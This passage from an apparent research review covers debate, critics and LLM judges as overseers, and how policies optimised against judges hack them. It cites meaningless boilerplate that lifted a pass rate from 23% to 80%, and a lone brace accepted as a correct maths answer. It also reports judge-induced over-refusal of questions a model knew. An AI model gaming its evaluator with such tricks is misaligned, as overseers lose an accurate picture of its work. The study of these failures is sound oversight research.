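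A more basic objection comes from game theory. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, treat a debate between two opponents as cheap talk, a game in which speeches affect the debaters' payoffs only through the verdict. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which the speeches carry no information. The judge therefore ignores them, which leaves neither debater anything to gain by being informative. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict than the judge could reach without the debate. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that debaters sometimes do better. But it shows the theory's weak point, which is that lying hurts a debater only if the judge can recognise when the lie has been exposed.

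### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

In most of the early successes, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models read a story and debate a question about it before a weaker judge that could not read the story. The judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judge more accurate. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakened once the judge could read the text, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by supplying quotations.

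*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and images, and the gains over consultancy shrank. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering the question alone when the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

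Debate's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. In standard consultancy, experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes debate's advantage in these studies to that arrangement. A judge who hears only a skilled defence of a wrong answer will do badly. In an optimisation loop, though, the model defends its own answer, which is usually more likely to be right than an assigned one. Open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer, is therefore a fairer comparison.

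Most optimisation loops resemble the second kind of experiment, because the judge and the debaters all see the same question and candidate output. If the debaters had a useful document, the developer could usually just show it to the judge. The exceptions are debaters that can do something the judge can't, such as run code or search a large archive. For the shop, a debater could look up a customer's order and present it as evidence.

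Recent experiments in which nothing is hidden from the judge have given mixed results. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on expert-level science and knowledge questions where two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. Weaker judges averaged 49.2% accuracy after a standard debate, about the same as tossing a coin between the two answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when each model instead looked for the crux of the disagreement and could adopt the other's answer, but this method assumes that the models are honest. The judge also contributes little, since it nearly always accepts an answer on which both models have agreed, even when that answer is wrong.

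Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and the judge chose between them before and after reading the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy left it near 50%. Among model judges not assigned a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Debate can therefore help human judges, but it may make a model judge either more or less accurate.

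### What a critic adds on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues ran the experiment closest to how an optimisation loop would use debate. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy, the critic, states whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the solution. Neither debater has to argue against its own assessment, so the critic can endorse a good solution.

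The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The proposers solved 61% to 74% of their tasks. The judges did worse on their own, especially on the puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%.

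The table gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The single-pass judge saw only the problem and the solution. Under consultancy, the judge also read the proposer's defence. Under "one critique", it saw the solution and the critic's opening statement, but no further speeches. The first column of figures treats the critic's own agreement or disagreement as the verdict, with no judge.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Critic alone | Single-pass judge | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
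|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 10.7% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 9.2% | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 21.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 20.3% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.7% | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

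Debate cut the errors sharply in the first three pairings and hardly at all in the last two. Elasky and colleagues prefer to report macro-F1, because a judge that accepted everything would have been wrong only 26% to 40% of the time. On macro-F1, debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the first three pairings. The changes in the other two, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were too small to distinguish from noise, although the experiment could have missed a true gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

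The first of these gains depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. Under the original instructions, the judge had to distrust the proposer and build its own test of the solution, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one case it rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, citing an error that a condition on the line above made impossible. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved by about 8 points and debate barely changed. The gap between them fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so about half of debate's apparent benefit had come from poor instructions to the consultancy judge. However, the simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B less accurate in every format.

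### Which errors disappear

In the three successful pairings, false positives as a share of all solutions, right and wrong, were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower in debate than in consultancy. Dividing false positives by the share of solutions that were wrong gives the false-positive rate defined earlier, which shows more clearly how often a wrong solution would be accepted in an optimisation loop. The figures are approximate because the sets of problems differed slightly between formats.

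| Debaters / judge | Single-pass judge | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 49% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 32% | 38% | 43% |

Even where debate worked, the judge still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, debate led to fewer false positives than consultancy, but slightly more than judging alone. When Opus judged alone, it rejected about a third of the correct solutions, and its acceptance rate was 5 points below the true accuracy. After a debate, it rejected almost no correct solutions, but its acceptance rate was almost 18 points too high. Its verdicts were far more accurate overall, but nearly all the remaining errors were wrong solutions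 it accepted, which rewards bad work.

On the puzzles, the proposer's explanation made correct rules easier to recognise, but it also made wrong rules more convincing. The critic countered this by naming a cell or an example that the wrong rule did not fit. Critics objected to a correct grid in under 2% of cases, because it is hard to invent a violation when the examples are there to compare. On code, they wrongly objected to between 3.0% and 10.7% of all solutions, often because they traced a program incorrectly, and a false trace looks plausible to a judge that isn't running the program.

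The rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. They had more effect on the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, changing 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but did not make it more accurate overall. They also made up most of the cost. For the first Qwen pairing, a single-pass verdict cost about 1.6 cents, a verdict after one critique 2.1 cents and a full debate 5.9 cents. DEEVO uses six of its nine calls per debate for rebuttals, and these results give little reason to expect them to improve its verdicts.

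Using more compute for consultancy did not have the same effect as adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues tested the two Qwen pairings with two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by a non-significant 2.1 points with the larger judge and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one. They did not test taking several votes from the single-pass judge.

An earlier experiment by the same group found that debate did worse than a single judge. On BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, the false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% with a single-pass judge. The group attributes this result to faults in the benchmark. Their review, which relied mostly on language models, flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, such as tests that rejected programs meeting the written specification. When a judge correctly accepts such a program, its verdict is counted as a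 false positive. This explanation is plausible, but the group reports no rerun of the debates on the corrected benchmark it has published, so part of the 90% may have been a real failure of debate.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the single-pass judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

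The table of errors shows the first condition. In the three successful pairings, the critic alone made far fewer errors than the single-pass judge. With gpt-oss the critic made more, and with the small Qwen pairing the difference was tiny. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict success, because this was true of every model, including those in the two pairings where debate did nothing. The judge's ability to solve the task did not predict success either. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight, yet after a debate it judged eleven in twelve solutions correctly. In prompt search, label-free verdicts tended to work better on tasks that the judge could solve, but a judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to confirm a specific objection.

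To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking itself. The judges in the successful pairings had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, whatever the format. The other two checked less when a critic was present, with the rate falling from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B. These judges seem to have relied on summarising what the critic said. No human checked Opus's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to dismiss easily.

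A critic's objection helped the judge find a bug in one transcript but not in another. In the first, the problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic brought up the lower bound, the judge derived it again and tested three nodes with a total of 3, which the program wrongly treated as possible. In the second transcript, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge checked the program with a table, but its row for zero cited a special case that the code did not contain. It then accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

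Five pairings are a small sample for a rule with two conditions. Even if the measured gap between critic and judge were unrelated to success, the three successful pairings would rank above the other two on it one time in ten by chance. Elasky and colleagues also considered other predictors before choosing this one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so these data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and two of the three code pairings failed, so the task may explain part of the split. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis and recommend that practitioners measure the gap on a small labelled sample of their own task before using debate.

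If the first condition holds, the critic is a better classifier than the judge, so a team building an optimisation loop could use the critic as the judge. Oversight researchers keep a separate judge because it stands in for a person, or for a weaker model that people trust more than the strong one. A team that only wants accurate scores doesn't have that reason to keep one. In all three successful pairings in the table, the critic's own verdict was about as accurate as the judge's verdict after a full debate, and it took one call.

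### When one model plays every role

One model played every role in DEEVO, so no participant was stronger than another. One might expect such a debate to add nothing, because the debaters are copies of the judge and know only what it already knows. A version of this argument underlies Choi and colleagues' theorem that discussion leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged.

In their model, each agent has some belief in each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to that belief. Suppose an agent has three units of belief in the right answer and two in a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears five answers, including its own, from agents with the same beliefs, and adds one unit of belief to an answer each time it hears it. On average, three of the five are right, which brings the totals to six and four, so the chance of a correct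 answer is still 60%. A single discussion can raise or lower that chance, but the changes average out over many questions. Voting does better because it combines the answers. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. But voting also amplifies a common mistake, since if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

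The experimental results mostly match the theorem. With five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a single copy averaged 62.0% accuracy, the best form of discussion 69.9% and a plain vote 72.4%. With Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school maths, discussion reached 94.0% and voting 94.3%. In one exception, copies were assigned different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and discussion reached 84.2% on medical questions while voting reached 82.4%. Discussion had the advantage of more model calls in these comparisons, since voting needs only the opening answers.

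Discussion can also do worse than the theorem predicts. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compared votes before and after two rounds of discussion in ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and in four on grade-school maths. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini stayed within a point of their opening vote's accuracy on every test, roughly as the theorem predicts. But three copies of Mistral-7B dropped from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, and one Llama with two Mistrals dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than the reverse, most readily when no other agent agreed with them. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not help. These models are small and old, but Carro and colleagues saw something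 similar in panels of identical model judges. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it.

However, the theorem may not apply to debates with a critic. Its agents learn from one another only by counting answers, so a counterexample has no more force than a bare vote. In reality, a single correct objection can overturn four confident answers if the listeners check it. A test by Choi and colleagues hints at how much accuracy this could add. When they used the answer key to lock in any correct answer that an agent gave during five rounds, average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% from voting. Some of that gain would come from having more attempts, but it shows that agents often gave right answers that were later dropped because the group could not recognise them.

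More direct evidence comes from a further run by Elasky and colleagues, in which Qwen3.5-122B acted as proposer, critic and judge on the code problems. Its macro-F1 was 0.801 as a single-pass judge and 0.847 when it also read the opening critique from another copy of itself, a statistically significant gain of 4.6 points. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 5.7 points. Full debate beat consultancy by less, 3.3 points with the original prompt and a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler one. So a critic can still help when it is no stronger than the judge, but the benefit here was roughly a quarter to a half of what it was for the smaller Qwen3.5-35B.

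The gain may have come from the critic's instructions rather than the debate. The critic's verdicts have a macro-F1 of about 0.86, calculated from the counts of right and wrong verdicts, compared with 0.80 for the same model judging the same solutions alone. The critic reached these verdicts before any speeches, from the problem and the solution, so it was in effect a single-pass judge with different instructions. This supports the idea that a model asked to criticise makes checks that it doesn't make when asked to judge. A team might therefore get the same benefit by giving its single judge the critic's prompt. Nobody has yet compared that option, or two or three votes by the single judge, with a debate that uses the same amount of compute on these tasks.

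The accuracy of a debate's verdict depends largely on whether the critic is free to agree. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models debate whether GPT-4's responses contained mistakes. The two models had to defend opposite verdicts, and one of them also acted as judge. Results were scored by F2, which penalises missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms. In four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, mainly because the judge missed many more of the mistakes. One debater always had to argue that the response was fine, and some debaters misread the task's requirements or made overconfident claims to win. Elasky's critic was free to agree, and it helped most judges miss fewer mistakes than they did under consultancy. DEEVO's debaters are told to stay loyal to one output, which makes its design closer to the one Chen and colleagues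 tested.

Chen and colleagues then asked the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and had a program check that their quotations appeared in the source. They report that this version beat a single model that used the same token budget to answer repeatedly and take a vote. This is one of the few positive results with a matched baseline, but the debaters were two different models. They calculated that pairs could avoid 18% to 77% of errors if the judge always sided with whichever model was right, and the reduction was larger for models from different companies. Two copies of the same model make fewer errors that differ, so the judge has fewer to correct, and the copies may also share the judge's self-preference, the tendency to overrate outputs like its own.

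## What happens to a judge's accuracy once a system is optimised against it?

The judges in the previous section marked outputs that nobody had optimised against them, but an optimisation loop changes the outputs. Suppose a model's wrong answers are either careless, in which case the judge accepts 10% of them, or plausible, in which case it accepts 90%. If 30% of the wrong answers are plausible at the start, the judge's false-positive rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. Training rewards the plausible ones far more often, so the model learns to write more of them. Once they make up 90% of its wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 82%, although the judge would still give any particular answer the same verdict as before. Statisticians call this distribution shift, because the mix of outputs is no longer the one on which the judge's accuracy was measured.

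Prompt search can cause the same shift. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which a judge checked whether an agent gave the right reasons for its findings. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent added boilerplate to every explanation, full of terms that the judge tended to pass. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the added text was meaningless. The judge's accuracy had also been overestimated before the loop began. Its developers had tuned it on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

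### The gap and its ceiling

Subtracting the true accuracy *a* from the earlier formula for the acceptance rate gives the judge–truth gap. With FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects (1 − TPR), it is

gap = (1 − *a*) · FPR − *a* · FNR.

The first term is the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives the same identity and points out that the gap is at most 1 − *a*, because the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap.

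In this example, 20 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. The table shows what happens if training raises the judge's false-positive rate from 65% to 90% without making any more answers correct.

| | FPR 65% | FPR 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52 | 72 |
| Acceptance rate | 71% | 91% |
| Judge–truth gap | 51 points | 71 points |
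| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 27% | 21% |

Someone watching only the judge would see a 20-point improvement, but the judge's discrimination has dropped from 0.30 to 0.05. A real gain of ten points in accuracy would now raise the acceptance rate by only half a point. These figures are realistic, since Zhou measured a rise from 65% to 91% in a model that trained on its own verdicts while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

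The ceiling explains why hacking is most visible on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. At 90% accuracy, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, and the judge in the right-hand column would show a gap of only 4.5 points. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good. The gap can even be zero when the two kinds of error cancel out, as they do at 60% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 20%.

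### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard account of how a true score changes as a system is optimised against a proxy, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true score with human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preference labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

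They measure how far optimisation has gone by the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the probability the optimised model gives its own outputs to the probability the original model gave them. It starts at 0 and grows as the two models diverge. The curves use its square root, *d*. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers, for example, gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a *d* of 2.4.

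With the gold score R set to 0 at the start, the curves are

best-of-N: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

Here α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both constants are fitted to the data separately for each method. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold near the start.

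The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-N, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (One of the paper's captions calls α/(2β) the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N would peak at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. The whole gain would be gone at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million. The decline would not show up in the proxy score, which in the experiments kept rising after the gold score had started to fall.

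Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its training examples, and keep rewarding length long after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high proxy scores would partly select for luck, so the true gain would be smaller than the gain in proxy score, but on average it would still be positive.

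The paper prints one question in full, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge. Among 100, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado. The tornado answer's proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model was hardly ground truth either. The curves show how far one model's preferences drift from another's, and the paper acknowledges that any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want would be an additional source of error.

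### From trained reward models to prompted judges

Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the law to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. Their version explained 97% to 99% of the variation when proxies of up to 4 billion parameters learned from a gold model of 70 billion. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as distribution shift. Its method periodically retrains the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to the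 old examples that most resemble what the language model now writes.

These remedies are for reward models trained on preference data. A prompted judge, an ordinary language model instructed to score outputs, has no such data to enlarge or reweight. When a model is trained against a prompted judge, its accuracy can still rise and then fall. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The judge's score climbed steeply while test accuracy peaked early, even though the judge could see the correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy first improved strongly and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early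 would also have avoided it, but knowing when to stop requires labels.

### Which errors a loop finds

A judge can be accurate overall and still have one flaw that training will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges that compared an answer with a reference. The six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on answers from the model being trained, but several accepted a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as a correct answer to a maths problem.

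A policy can learn a trick that fools the judge only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of answers that use the trick by the share of those the judge accepts (the false-positive rate) and by the number of answers in a training step. They call the product exposure. If 2% of 256 answers consist of a lone brace and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3 rewarded tricks per step. Twelve of their 36 main training runs ended in exploitation. The first trick to take over had the highest exposure in all twelve, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

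The judge's overall accuracy was an even worse guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge, specially trained as a verifier, was more accurate than the model it was built from (0.979 against 0.933). But it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model, and policies exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original.

However, the researchers had to fine-tune the policy to produce these tricks, because the original, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiment supports the prediction of which loophole comes first but doesn't show how often such loopholes arise on their own.

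All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO explains much of this because it scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. In a group of eight, a trick that produces the only accepted answer scores about 2.5, whereas each of six accepted answers scores about 0.5. A low-accuracy task therefore rewards each successful trick more, and it also leaves more room for judged accuracy to exceed actual accuracy.

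Wrong rejections also do damage, which can be harder to notice. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. The Llama model trained on this judge's verdicts then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had reliably got right before training. Blocking the words "I don't know" recovered 94% of the correct answers. Overall accuracy and abstention rates were much the same as if the judge had rejected answers at random. Wrong rejections also make the gap in the gap identity smaller.

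Wrong acceptances spread much less to new questions in these runs. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. A false fact about one city is no use for a question about another, but the form of an answer can carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the habit spread to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that hacking will generalise most where a persuasive manner works on any question, as it can in worked solutions to maths problems.

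### Small models against frozen judges

Haosen Wang tested this case in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the October 2026 study mentioned earlier that found no accuracy gains. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge read a problem and a solution without a reference answer, and the reward was its rescaled confidence that the final answer was right. Wang trained each of twelve policy–judge pairs two to four times, for at least 150 steps per run.

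In the table, AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The fooled fraction is roughly the share of wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at first but accepted late in training. The gap is the acceptance rate minus the accuracy at step 150. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on 200 held-out problems.

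| Policy | Judge | AUC | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Gap at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 91 points | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 66 points | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 25 points | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 80 points | 0.83 |
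| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 58 points | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 98 points | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 73 points | 0.85 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56 points | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 31 points | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 17 points | 0.41 |
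| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 49 points | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 61% → 47% | not logged | – | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang logged it. Accuracy never rose much. The largest gain in a pair's mean was 0.037, about one standard error, and that was the best of about two dozen checks during training. Individual runs gained up to 0.085, so small real improvements remain possible. Gao's curves begin with a rise in the true score, but Wang's runs showed no detectable rise of this kind.

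The gap can be at most 100 points minus the policy's current accuracy, so the starting accuracy gives a safe bound only if training does not make the policy worse. In the OLMo-2-1B row, the policy started at 33% accuracy, which would have limited the gap to 67 points if accuracy had not fallen, but accuracy collapsed and the gap reached 98 points.

Wang tested whether the judges caused the lack of progress with a gold-reward control, which repeated the same training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the training could improve that policy, but the judges' rewards did not. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable gain, so its lack of progress cannot be attributed to the judges. The control had only two runs per policy.

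Even a developer with an answer key could have misread these runs. Models usually sample their answers with some randomness during training, and the accuracy of those samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. After 50 steps against Qwen2.5-3B, the larger policy's sampled answers were 23 points more accurate. But when it always chose the most likely next word, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving the answer it was already most likely to give.

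The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. Of 220 that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. One solution correctly counted three people's drawings as 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge still accepted it. A filter for strange strings would catch the tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied but not these errors.

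### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy?

Researchers disagree about what determines how severely and how quickly a policy hacks its judge. Some attribute it to the capability gap, or how much stronger or weaker the judge is than the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the success of oversight as a game whose outcome depends on the ratings of the overseer and the overseen. Others attribute it to how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them.

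If the judge's lead over the policy matters, a developer who upgrades the policy must upgrade the judge too, whereas a good judge stays useful as the policy improves if its own quality is what matters.

Most experiments change both the judge's accuracy and how far it lags behind the policy. When Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's step-by-step reasoning, hacking sped up, but the weakened judge was both less accurate and further behind the policy, so either difference could explain the result. Either could also explain Wang's finding that, within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply.

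Changing the policy while keeping the judge fixed is more informative. Gao and colleagues did this with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that the peak depends more on the judge's quality than on the policy's size, though they tested only two policy sizes and used trained reward models. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* also cites a 2025 study by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov on creative writing, which varied the sizes of the policy and the judge and found that the judge's size mattered most. A 2026 paper with the same title as their study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, plots results for both sizes against KL divergence but does not fit a scaling law to them.

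Wang chose two comparisons in which the views predict different outcomes. In the first, the 0.5B policy trained against Qwen2.5-3B and the 1.5B policy against Qwen2.5-7B. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy, so on the capability-gap view its fooled fraction should have risen no faster than the 7B judge's. It reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with about 45 for the 7B judge. The second comparison had the same outcome. Across all 12 pairs, the fooled fraction late in training correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and only −0.30 with its lead.

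These results favour judge quality, but the evidence is too weak to confirm that, because it depends on whether the two correlations differ from each other. The difference between them was −0.38 (95% interval −0.95 to 0.00). For the pace of hacking, it was 0.36 (0.00 to 0.91). Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 12 pairs as independent when many share a judge or a policy.

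Adding more policies would help separate the explanations much more than adding more judges. Wang defines the lead as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With only two policies, the second term takes only two values. Ranking by lead therefore gives the same order as ranking by AUC among the seven judges paired with the 0.5B policy, and among the five paired with the 1.5B policy, so only the contrast between the two policies can separate the explanations.

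A judge's AUC also depends on the policy it is judging. All four judges tested on both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B's, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.68. The larger, better policy's mistakes were presumably harder to spot. If so, AUC already partly reflects the judge's lead over the policy.

The study barely tests a judge clearly weaker than the policy, the case that most worries proponents of the capability-gap view. Qwen3-0.6B was the only judge smaller than its policy, and it solved only slightly fewer of the held-out problems (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model generation, and it was fooled so thoroughly that this left no room to see any further effect of being weaker than the policy.

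AUC may still be a useful warning before training. In a blind test on three new judges, it correctly ranked them by how badly the policy would fool them, but a random ranking would do that one time in six. AUC also missed differences between model families. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had similar AUCs, 0.84 and 0.83, but their fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.85. AUC is measured on the answers a policy writes at the start, so it doesn't cover the answers the policy later learns, which cause the damage.

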